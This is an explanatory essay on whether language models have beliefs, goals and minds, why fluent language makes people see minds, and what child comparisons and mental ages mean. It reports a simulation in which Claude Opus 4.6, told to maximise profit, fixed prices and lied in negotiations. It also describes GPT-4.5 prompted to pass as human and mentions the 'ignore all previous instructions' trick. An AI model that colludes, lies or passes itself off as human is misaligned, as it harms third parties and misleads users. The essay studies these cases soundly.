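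| Hardware instance | The model running on particular chips | A conversation can move between machines, and each machine serves many conversations |
| Virtual instance | One running copy, realised on different machines over time | A company can switch models during a conversation, and the user still seems to be talking to the same thing |
| Thread | A series of processing steps linked by the history of one conversation | A single prompt can completely change how it behaves |
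| Character | The Assistant, or whatever part the model is playing | It may be no more real than a character in a novel |

Chalmers prefers the thread, because each step inherits the memory of the conversation so far. On his view, the people in Lima and Oslo are talking to two different things. He compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which two selves with separate memories share one body. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* uses a more familiar example, an Amazon shopping cart. Computers around the world store and display the cart, but it is still a single, real cart whose contents a customer can buy.

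Congdon replies that if a user tells a chatbot to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs will "invert instantly", although the thread continues. He suspects that these quasi-beliefs are really predictions about what someone would say in a given context. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) instead locates the character in the conversation, where the user and one or more models sustain it together, and argues that it may be useful to treat the character as having beliefs and desires.

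A language model's beliefs and goals may not all belong to the same thing. The fact that Paris is the capital of France is stored in the weights, so every conversation can draw on it, but the fact that a particular user is allergic to nuts may appear in only one conversation. If the model plays a villain who despises the user, the contempt belongs to the character. The question of what "Claude believes" can therefore have several correct answers, depending on which belief is in question.

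### Heads or tails

Congdon's villain raises the practical question of how stable a model's preferences are. Marks and colleagues tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an imaginary coin toss. They wrote a message in the user's voice that assigned one task to heads and another to tails. In one version, heads meant calculating the odds of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water as harmfully as possible. The message stopped just before the result of the toss, and the model had to finish it. It wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent.

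The researchers made 50 versions of the test by pairing each of five tasks the model preferred with each of five it did not, and by swapping heads and tails. Claude generally favoured the side of the coin that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side about 50 per cent. The preference therefore came from post-training, and it held when the tasks and wording changed. It also appeared when Claude was writing the user's words instead of the Assistant's, which is evidence against the idea that only the character has preferences. But the post-trained model may simply have learned to expect conversations to stay harmless, and Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle where the preferences lie. Avoiding mass poisoning is also an easy case, and a model that does so reliably might still have no stable preference between writing a poem and writing an essay.

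Beliefs are harder to measure. Millière and Buckner describe attempts to train probes, like the one used to read the Othello board, to identify which statements a model treats as true. The probes did worse than chance when researchers tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They had probably learned to recognise plain, positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia. The probes' failure doesn't prove that models have no beliefs, but it makes confident claims about what a model believes premature.

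The obvious alternative is to ask the model, but its answers about itself are often wrong:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".
- OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.
- A Claude model in charge of a vending machine promised to bring a customer's order itself, dressed in a blazer and tie.

Researchers also wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave it this goal. If a model makes false claims about its body and invents a goal to complete a sentence, its claim to enjoy helping people is poor evidence that it does. Its denials of feelings are also poor evidence, because developers can train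 a chatbot to make them. A model's choices are more informative, provided the tests vary the wording.

Whether language models are conscious is a separate question, because most of these theories define beliefs and goals by how a system represents things and acts, not by whether it feels anything. Interpretationists can attribute beliefs to a system that has no experiences, as long as its behaviour fits. Some philosophers and scientists think experience depends on the chemistry of living bodies, but they could still accept that a computer has goals. Others tie experience to kinds of information processing that a future system might have. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current models are unlikely to be conscious. Someone who rejects that consensus would still have to argue separately about the models' beliefs and goals.

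### Hours of work on someone else's task

Marks and colleagues describe a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to run a business and maximise its profits. The model agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut costs. Was it an agent, or a tool that someone had misdirected?

The case for calling it a tool is that someone else supplied its purpose. That person wanted profit, and the system looked for ways to get it. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who thinks a system with desires must pursue goals, use them in practical reasoning, and have acquired a coherent set of them through learning. Most language-model agents fall short because they work towards goals that designers specified. Millière and Buckner also cite Leonard Dung, who thinks agency has several dimensions and rates language models low on autonomy because they wait for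 prompts. They conclude that these systems are more like passive tools than "self-initiating actors".

The case for calling the system an agent is that it chose price-fixing for its effects, when the user had asked only for profit. During a long task, it may make hundreds of choices that nobody anticipated. A sales manager who fixes prices to meet a target is responsible for doing so, even if someone else set the target. Butlin's own test for agency is whether a system can learn to select actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. Many language-model systems arguably meet that test.

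Both answers can be correct, because one concerns where the purpose came from and the other concerns how the system pursues it. But unlike the system, the manager also has purposes of her own, such as keeping her job, seeing her children and perhaps staying out of prison, and any of these might lead her to refuse. Purposes like these, which no user or maker supplied, would make a system more than a tool. This standard differs from Gopnik's, which is whether a system can explore the world and revise its views.

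Claude's aversion to poisoning cities doesn't qualify as a goal of its own, since Anthropic trained it to refuse harmful requests. The malice that appeared after training on insecure code is a better candidate, because nobody intended it. But so far it looks like a trait of a character that the training happened to select. It would be stronger evidence of a goal if it guided the system's actions across unrelated tasks and persisted under different prompts, even when it made the system worse at its users' tasks. Researchers could test for that, but *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that there is still little evidence on how memory, tools and the ability to act bear on such questions.

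## Why does fluent language make people see a human mind?

Most people judge a chatbot by how it talks, as they would judge a stranger, and never run tests like these. If a woman at a bus stop says the number 12 will be late because of the roadworks on the bridge, you can infer that she knows the route and probably wants to catch the bus. Such inferences are nearly always right, because people learn to speak while also learning about buses, bridges and each other. A language model can produce the same sentence without ever having waited for a bus, because it learned from the writing of people who have.

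Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, call it a fallacy to infer good thinking from good language. They distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is using language to get things done in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence also requires reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people have in mind.

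### Grammar without thought, and thought without grammar

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was much better at writing grammatical sentences than at writing meaningful ones. Given the opening "The meaning of life is", it wrote sentences such as "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics", which are grammatical but mean almost nothing. Later models could correctly use the pattern "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when then told that the syntax was better, they had trouble inferring that the semantics was better too.

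The opposite happens in people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to speak or understand speech, often after a stroke. Some of them can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about cause and effect. This fits with brain scans of healthy people, in which the areas that respond to reading or speaking do not respond to doing sums or reading computer code. Even among humans, fluent speech is an imperfect guide to knowledge, since people with semantic dementia can go on speaking after they have forgotten that pumpkins are usually orange.

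Newer models have overcome the failures that Mahowald and colleagues listed. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones, and GPT-4 still struggled with large numbers, but models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Their explanation for the failures has held up better. They argued that learning to predict the next word was enough to master the form of language but seemed insufficient for other abilities, which often took extra training or separate tools. Developers have since relied heavily on both, by rewarding models for answers verified as correct and by letting them run programs.

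The two abilities also seem partly separate in Claude, which stayed fluent when Anthropic's researchers disabled most of its reasoning. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) discusses the idea that models might use language better if the separation were as sharp as in the brain.

Models have improved, but inferring intelligence from fluent language is no safer than before. A model that can prove a theorem and one that can't add three-digit numbers may both write a good paragraph, so readers need some other way to tell them apart.

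### ELIZA and the word "blork"

People saw minds in computers long before computers could write a good paragraph. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations by rearranging what the user had just written. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) compares the program to a foreigner who knows very little English but wants to seem interested.

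ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and applied a rule attached to the most important one. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", keep only what came between them and reply "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule would turn "It seems that you blork me" into "What makes you think I blork you", because it doesn't depend on the verb's meaning. If ELIZA found no keyword, it made an empty remark or returned to something the user had written earlier.

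Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a psychotherapist because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that this assumption comes from the patient, who also credits the therapist with background knowledge and insight.

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was a program, but after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. He later concluded that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024). Douglas Hofstadter described what became known as the ELIZA effect, people's readiness to "read far more understanding than is warranted into strings of symbols" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024).

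The secretary's request is weaker evidence of delusion than Weizenbaum thought. People who keep a diary don't want their employer reading it either, and they don't believe the diary understands them. ELIZA's best-known conversation, with an unhappy young woman, also calls for some caution. Berry and Ciston found several versions of it, and the archive records suggest that someone tidied it up before publication. Better evidence comes from Weizenbaum's recollection that psychiatrists around Boston, most of whom he called "instant converts", urged him to develop the program for their profession.

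### Being polite to a desktop computer

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people follow social rules with a machine. Their experiment relied on the fact that people, out of politeness, praise a teacher more to the teacher's face than when somebody else asks.

A computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, gave a test, and said it had done an excellent job as a tutor. Ten students then used the same computer to rate its performance, and ten used an identical one in another room. On the study's index, the first group's ratings averaged 5.6 and the second group's 4.5. The first group had apparently been polite to the computer, even though it had no face or voice and the researchers had it call itself "this computer", never "I".

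Nass later said in a 2010 Marketplace interview, *Minding your p’s and q’s with your laptop*, that people think of computers as "only a tool" but apply social rules to them. He thought they did so without knowing it and would deny it if asked. If he was right, someone's sincere statement that a chatbot is just a tool does not reliably predict how they will treat it.

However, the original result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people, following the original script closely. Both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suspects that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Alternatively, participants may have assumed the two computers shared data over the internet and been polite to both. The original groups were also small, so the first result may have been partly luck.

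*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that people will still respond socially to chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and give stronger social cues. That is plausible, but the failed replication means we should not assume that people are always polite to machines.

### A nineteen-year-old who never uses full stops

ELIZA has also served as a comparison in modern versions of Turing's imitation game. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) describes an early one, in which each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and then decided whether it was a person. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent and real people only 67 per cent.

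*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the harder side-by-side test that GPT-4.5 passed, with 284 students and online workers and 1,023 games. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona to play raised its share of wins from 36 to 73 per cent, and giving one to Meta's model Llama raised its share from 38 to 56 per cent.

Both versions of GPT-4.5 had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background information such as recent news. The persona prompt also gave the model a character to play, a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, doesn't know much about the world and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The model had to leave out apostrophes, never end a sentence with a full stop, and usually reply in fewer than five words. The weights were the same with either prompt, so the prompt accounts for the difference of 37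 percentage points.

Jones and Bergen deny that the model won through tricks alone, because it had to seem more human than a real person each time. They have a point, since ELIZA couldn't have followed the prompt. GPT-4.5 could because it had learned from a vast amount of text how such a teenager writes. But the persona also made the task easier, because its very short replies left little room for mistakes. A typical game had only eight messages, so an interrogator might have had only a few dozen words from the model to judge.

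The interrogators' comments show that they judged by more than intelligence. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or because, as one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". ELIZA didn't fit their idea of how an AI behaves. Interrogators did best when they wrote something strange to see how the other side reacted, or used a known trick such as "ignore all previous instructions".

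### Two speakers named Paisia

*Theory of AI Mind* (Dietz, Outa and colleagues, 2023) investigated whether people have to learn to treat a talking device like a person or start out that way. It used a video about a man named Scotty. In his office, Scotty tells someone named Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then goes to the dining room and tells a second Paisia that it is actually "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Back in the office, he asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song. The question is which song the first Paisia will play.

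In one version, both Paisias were women, and the first would play "The Wheels on the Bus" because she hadn't heard about the change. In the other, they were smart speakers in the same house, which can share what they learn, so the first would play "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Most of the 57 adults in the study gave these answers, whether or not they owned smart speakers.

The 131 children, aged three to eight, treated the speakers just as they treated the women. From about the age of five, they expected each speaker to know only what Scotty had told it. The oldest children with several speakers at home may have been starting to answer differently, but the evidence was inconclusive.

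The experiment shows that children apply what they know about people to a new kind of thing, which is a sensible way to start. It doesn't show that they think a speaker has feelings, because they were only asked which song it would play. Their answer would even be correct for two conversations with a chatbot that keeps no memory between them.

### What adults think they are talking to

Adults are better than children at predicting speakers, but many are unsure whether a chatbot has experiences. The psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming surveyed 300 people in the United States about ChatGPT. Two-thirds thought it had some degree of consciousness, according to the University of Waterloo, and people who used it more often were more likely to think so. The survey doesn't show whether using ChatGPT causes this belief or people who already see a mind in it enjoy using it more.

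*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a follow-up experiment from the summer of 2024, in which 57 per cent of 410 Americans attributed some consciousness to a large language model. That figure includes everyone who chose more than 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, and the median answer was only 6. On the same scale, participants gave an average rating of 59 to abilities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, but 12 to those related to experience, such as fear and happiness. Participants thus tended to distinguish between a system that can think and one that can feel, much as philosophers do.

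For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". They then sorted the answers into 20 groups.

| Comparison | Share of answers | An idea behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | A calculator or an engine needs good input |
| Brain | 10% | It can reason and solve problems |
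| Search engine | 9% | It finds answers in a mass of data |
| Assistant | 8% | It takes on tasks but makes mistakes |
| Library | 5% | It holds what people have written |
| Child | 4% | It learns from those around it |
| Friend | 2% | It knows a lot and is there to ask |
| Thief | 0.5% | It takes other people's work |

No single comparison for AI dominates. As many people compare it to a brain as to a tool. Those who compare it to a tool or a library are close to the view of Gopnik and her colleagues.

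To measure how human-like each comparison was, the researchers had a language model calculate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "He is a teacher" is much more likely than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. By this measure, human-like comparisons became 34 per cent more common during the study. Comparisons to a friend, a teacher or a child became more common, while those to a computer or a search engine became rarer. The comparisons also came to imply more warmth but slightly less competence, so Americans' growing tendency to see AI as human was apparently not due to its seeming more capable.

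### Where the impression comes from

At least four things contribute to the impression of a mind, and different people control them. The first is the human habit of attributing minds to things. ELIZA shows that this habit can create the impression almost unaided, since the program learned from no text and nobody trained it to please. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review of research on artificial agents in which users attributed beliefs and intentions even to systems they acknowledged had none. The habit is strongest when a system uses language and responds to what the user has just said.

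Unlike ELIZA, a language model learns to continue text in which people mention their childhoods, their doubts and what they had for lunch, so it learns to produce such remarks itself. This is why Claude could write about "our ancestors" without anyone intending it. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* reports that people attribute more conscious experience to a system that uses phrases such as "I might be wrong", takes an emotional tone or refers to its own past. According to research described in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, emotion and self-reflection influence these judgments more than apparent knowledge does, although the same cue can make one person more inclined to see consciousness and another less.

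Post-training then favours whichever of these habits human raters like, such as sounding attentive and kind, whether or not anything in the model corresponds to kindness. This may make a chatbot easier to like but also easier to recognise as a machine. GPT-4.5 had already been through post-training, yet it usually lost without a persona and did much better as a teenager who barely made an effort.

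The last reason is the company's design choices, which are the easiest to change. A chatbot could write "this program" instead of "I", and it doesn't need a human name. Jones and Bergen delayed each message to imitate the time a person takes to read, think and type. Companies that sell artificial companions go much further. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* describes apps such as Replika and Character.AI, whose users form lasting relationships with characters they can design themselves.

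Removing "I" would probably weaken the impression of a human mind without ending it, since Nass's computer never used the word. Labels have limits too. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* points out that telling users they are dealing with an AI leaves the human-like cues in place, though it may change how users interpret them. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew she was talking to a program, so a label would have told her nothing new.

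### Who takes the advice?

A human-like manner matters in practice if it leads people to rely on a system more than they should. Colombatto and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted self-driving cars more when the cars had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affects how well a car drives.

In their own experiment with ChatGPT, participants answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how good the advice was.

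When the advice contradicted them, participants changed their answer 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was about 63 per cent both before and after they saw the advice, which was itself right about as often.

Participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice much more often. Those who thought it had more feelings took its advice slightly less often, and belief in its consciousness did not make people follow it more. Yet people who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT said they trusted it more in general. A survey that measured only stated trust would have given the wrong idea of whether people follow its advice.

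These results are reassuring about the danger that people will follow a chatbot's advice because they think it has feelings, but less so about fluency, which can also make a system seem intelligent. The experiment didn't test the effect of fluency directly, because the advice was only the name of a country. It also concerned population figures, and a lonely person asking a companion app about a divorce may weigh advice differently.

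The words people use for AI are also linked to how much they trust it. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, age, sex, ethnicity, use of AI and the date of the survey explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the comparisons people chose, and how human-like, warm and competent these were, raised the figure to 21 per cent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less.

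The participants chose their own comparisons, so the word "tool" may only reflect an opinion they already held, and calling a chatbot a tool might not make anyone more careful with it. Wording can change opinions in other areas, though. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which people who read about crime as a "virus" supported rehabilitation more than people who read about it as a "beast". Researchers could test this with chatbots by describing the same system as a tool to half the participants and as an assistant to the rest, then giving everyone some bad advice. The word "tool" might even increase reliance, since people seldom check a calculator's answers.

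### What a false alarm proves

Some critics of AI go straight from ELIZA to the conclusion that today's chatbots have no intelligence either. A short calculation shows why that doesn't follow. The odds that a system is intelligent, after it has given you the impression of a mind, are:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the impression if it is intelligent ÷ chance of the impression if it is not)

Suppose, using an invented figure, that any fluent system gives the impression of a human mind 90 per cent of the time, whether or not it is intelligent. The ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the impression doesn't change the odds that the system is intelligent. It isn't evidence against intelligence either, so judging whether the system is intelligent requires other evidence.

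We can tell from ELIZA's rules that it understood neither "hate" nor "blork", because they handle both words in the same way. Weizenbaum wrote that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer no longer thinks it intelligent. That was fair to ELIZA, but the effect depends on what the explanation contains. The explanation of how Claude works out how many legs a spider has makes its answer more impressive than it looked from outside.

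*Deflating Deflationism* calls people "deflationists" if they think every attribution of a mind to a language model is mistaken. Deflationists often add that such attributions lead to misplaced trust. One of their arguments is that describing a model's mechanism makes talk of beliefs and goals unnecessary, which *Three frameworks for AI mentality* calls "often too quick". The warning about trust can be right even if deflationism is wrong. For example, a chatbot might reason well about a user's divorce but have no concern for the user. Someone who took its warm tone for concern would then be mistaken about its feelings, even if the chatbot is intelligent.

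Judging thought by language can also make people underestimate it. Someone with global aphasia may be unable to order a coffee but still win at chess, and a stranger who heard only the attempt to order would think them far less capable than they are. People can make the same mistake about a machine that solves a problem in a way no person would, or explains its solution badly.

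## What does it mean to say that an AI is as intelligent as a child?

When Americans completed the sentence "AI is like ...", about one answer in 25 compared it to a child. Engineers and journalists also make the comparison, often giving an exact age. People made it before there were chatbots, and they have used it to mean different things.

### From Turing's notebook to a nine-year-old's brain

Turing (1950) made the comparison in the same paper as the imitation game. He estimated that about sixty people might need fifty years to write a program for an adult mind by hand, so he proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", which would leave the programmer little to write. If the first child machine learned badly, the experimenter could alter it and try again.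 This would resemble evolution but go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a remedy instead of waiting for a helpful mutation.

Turing also expected some difficulties in schooling the machine. It would have no legs, so it could not be asked to fill the coal scuttle, and the other children would make fun of it. He wasn't too concerned about the legs, because Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, had shown that education needs only some kind of two-way communication. Rewards and punishments would not be enough, because a teacher who used nothing else could convey only as much information as the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing had taught a few things to a simple child machine of his own, but he thought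 his method too unorthodox to count the experiment as a success.

Turing wanted to start from a child's mind, not to measure the machine against children. Gopnik values his idea for what it implies about learning. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, she argues that adults may use knowledge but children construct it from experience. Her example is a four-year-old who noticed the clock high on a tower at Berkeley. After a few minutes, he explained that people must have put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. GPT-3 replied that the clock was there to tell the time. The boy's answer is more inventive, but GPT-3's was correct, and nothing had indicated that an inventive answer was wanted. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, Gopnik describes childhood as a protected period for trying out a wide range of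 ideas before the pursuit of goals narrows the search.

A machine that can match adults at some tasks but not a one-year-old at others has no obvious mental age. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. According to Epoch AI, Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had longer to improve the older skills, which makes them harder to reproduce. Epoch AI finds this inadequate, because basic communication is also an old skill and computers exchange information much faster than people do.

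In 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Scientific American's *Google Engineer Claims AI Chatbot Is Sentient* quotes his remark that, had he not known LaMDA was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or eight who "happens to know physics". This was an impression from conversation, and it is a poor estimate of age because children that young don't usually know physics. The computer scientist Laura Edelson replied in NYU Tandon's *Google engineer believed chatbot had become an 8-year-old child* that a surface-level conversation about philosophy is not particularly different from one about movies.

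The following year, TechRadar's *ChatGPT is only 2 months old* said the chatbot had the brain of a nine-year-old. The headline was based only on the Stanford researcher Michal Kosinski's tests of whether a model could tell that a character in a story believed something false. The article gives the score both as 94 per cent and as 17 out of 20, which is 85 per cent. Kosinski later used a new set of tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of them, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025). GPT-4 was the stronger model, but its estimated age was three years lower because the test had changed.

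In January 2024 the writer Elizabeth Spiers wrote in a New York Times essay that ChatGPT reminded her of her eight-year-old son. She thought AI needed "to be parented", learning good behaviour as children do. A newsletter from The New York Times (2024) quotes her view that the technology "still needs adult supervision", and her doubt whether the adults were equipped to provide it.

### Level, learning, upbringing and innocence

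These comparisons have at least four meanings. The headline about a nine-year-old's brain means that a system does as well as nine-year-olds on some test. Turing and Gopnik were interested in how a system learns. Spiers says that AI needs an upbringing. People who call AI a child may also mean that it is innocent or dependent, so adults have to look after it and take the blame for what it does.

None of these claims implies the others. A pocket calculator does sums at least as well as a ten-year-old but has never learned anything. A machine that learned exactly as babies do might know as much as an adult after thirty years, and would then be a poor example of childlike intelligence. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence concerns level, while Chollet's concerns learning.

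The comparison with upbringing has some basis in how developers work. In *ChatGPT is More Like Google Maps Than a Chimpanzee*, a writer whose job is to evaluate and steer a language model recalls comparing one model's launch to taking an unruly child to dinner at a friend's house. The team had selected good responses for the model to imitate but couldn't know exactly what it would do. The writer still finds the comparison misleading, because parents can usually recognise a child's motives even when the child surprises them. Developers also can't scold a model, so they have to write policies and collect examples for things a child would find obvious.

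The essay also objects to the suggestion that AI is more like a wild animal, because a lion cub is born with a lion's instincts while an untrained network guesses at random. A baby is also born with reflexes, needs and a temperament, so Turing's notebook comparison fits an untrained network better than it fits a newborn. Another difference is that parents raise a child partly for the child's own sake, whereas companies train a chatbot to be useful and safe for other people.

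Comparing a chatbot to a child is harder to defend when it implies that the chatbot is innocent. If a four-year-old tells a stranger where the spare key is, we excuse her because she can't foresee how the stranger might use it. A chatbot that can explain in detail how burglars use such information doesn't have that excuse, although it may be blameless for another reason, such as being a tool. Calling it a child can also mislead people about its maker's responsibility. We don't hold parents responsible for everything their children do, because nobody designs a child, but a company decides how to train a chatbot and when to release it.

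Like a young child, a chatbot depends on people, who supply its electricity, computers and nearly all its tasks. But a child becomes less dependent as she becomes more capable, and there is no reason to expect this of a chatbot. It could become much better at mathematics and still need a company to keep it running.

### What a mental age measures

The claim about level is the easiest to test, because psychologists have long assigned ages to abilities. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon began developing their intelligence test in Paris in 1905. A child's mental age is the age at which the average child gets the same score. The original intelligence quotient (IQ) was mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old with a mental age of nine had an IQ of 150. Modern tests instead compare children with others of the same age and set the average at 100.

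Mental age is a convenient summary because children's abilities tend to grow together. A child who can explain why people wear sunscreen can very probably also name a picture of an umbrella. The summary is unreliable for a test-taker with an unusual combination of abilities.

In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (2015), Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues gave the verbal part of a standard intelligence test for young children to ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts that volunteers had entered on the web. Short programs translated each question into a database query. ConceptNet's total score was average for a four-year-old but below average for children of five to seven. It did best on vocabulary and on finding what two things have in common, worse on general information, and worst on word reasoning and on comprehension, the part most closely linked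 to common sense.

Because of these differences, Ohlsson and colleagues warned that the total did not show that ConceptNet had a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They were right to be cautious. An examiner calculates the verbal score from three of five subtests and has some choice about which. For most children the choice should matter little, but ConceptNet would have scored much higher on vocabulary, information and similarities than on information, word reasoning and comprehension, and the rules allow both combinations.

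### One score, two patterns

This difficulty can be stated exactly. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) describes item response theory, a branch of statistics that separates the ability of whoever answers a question from the difficulty of the question itself. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is:

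P = e^(θ−δ) / (1 + e^(θ−δ))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and e is about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is one half when they are equal and approaches 1 as ability rises further above difficulty.

For a child with an ability of 0 and an easy question with a difficulty of −1, the difference is 1, so the probability of a correct answer is 2.718 / 3.718, or about 0.73. For a hard question with a difficulty of 1, it is about 0.27. A hypothetical AI model with the reverse pattern would be more likely to answer the hard question correctly than the easy one.

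| | Easy question (δ = −1) | Hard question (δ = 1) | Expected score on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child (θ = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| AI model | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Their expected scores are the same, so a simple total would give them the same mental age. But no single value of ability, θ, describes the AI model. Its result on the easy question fits an ability of −2, and its result on the hard one fits an ability of 2. Under the Rasch model, test-takers of any ability are more likely to pass the easier question. A single number can therefore describe only test-takers who find the questions difficult in the same order.

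A tester can make the same AI model look younger or older than the child just by changing the mix of questions. On a test with ten of these easy questions and ten hard ones, the child and the AI model both have an expected score of 10. If the tester adds ten more easy questions, the child's expected score rises to 17.3 out of 30 and the AI model's only to 12.7. Fitting the Rasch formula to these totals still gives the child an ability of 0, but it gives the AI model about −0.75. If the tester adds ten hard questions instead, the child's estimated ability stays at 0 and the AI model's rises to about 0.75.

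Real models are less extreme than this invented one. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that language models can reproduce much of the human order of difficulty, but the agreement varies widely between subjects and tests. In one of the studies it cites, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a national examination in Brazil. Smaller models sometimes resemble people more closely than larger ones, so models do not necessarily become more humanlike as they improve.

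### 1,547 children and a rotated shape

Comparing AI directly with children requires giving both the same questions. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) did this in June 2026 with vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, and 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. Of the children, 1,020 took the tests at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany, and 188 in a laboratory in Canada. The children gave 309,108 answers in total.

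There were six tasks, all with multiple-choice answers:

- **Vocabulary:** match a word to one of four pictures.
- **Sentence understanding:** match a sentence to one of four pictures.
- **Mathematics:** identify and compare numbers, do arithmetic and work with fractions.
- **Theory of mind:** answer questions about what characters in a story believe or feel.
- **Matrix reasoning:** find the missing picture in a three-by-three pattern.
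- **Mental rotation:** decide which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is its mirror image.

Children get bored with questions that are too easy and frustrated by those that are too hard, so the program matched the difficulty of its questions to each child. Two children might therefore both get half their answers right on very different questions. Tan and colleagues used the Rasch model and closely related models to put everyone on a common scale, and allowed for lucky guesses.

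The strongest models tested were OpenAI's GPT 5.3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests also included open models from five families, ranging from 256 million to 38 billion weights. Each model answered every English question at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

Larger models generally did better. Models were good at vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, and in one comparison GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the mathematics questions correctly. They were worse at matrix reasoning. In mental rotation, every model scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

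When whole tasks were compared, their difficulty for models partly matched their difficulty for children, and the match was closer for stronger models. Even the commercial models matched the children significantly less closely than two random halves of the children matched each other, apparently because these models did so well on vocabulary and so badly on rotation.

Within each task, the agreement between children and models about which questions were hard was mostly positive but weak. Children had the most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while models had the most trouble counting the objects in a picture. Flat shapes were easier to rotate than solid ones for children, but harder for models. A teacher can safely assume that a pupil who can work with fractions can also count, but the same assumption about an AI model may be wrong. These results are far from meeting the Rasch model's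 requirement that the order of difficulty be the same for both groups.

Tan and colleagues also compared the models' mistakes with children's. If most children who miss a vocabulary question choose the picture of a goat, a model that tends to choose the goat resembles them more than one that tends to choose the boat. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' answers were most like those of less able children, who were often younger, while larger models' answers were more like those of abler children. Calling a weak model childlike is therefore partly accurate on these tasks. For vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the resemblance depended mainly on the particular model.

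Tan and colleagues did not give any model a mental age, and given their results, one would not be very informative. An average over the six tasks would hide the difference between perfect mathematics and guesswork in mental rotation, and it would change if the researchers added more vocabulary or removed the shapes.

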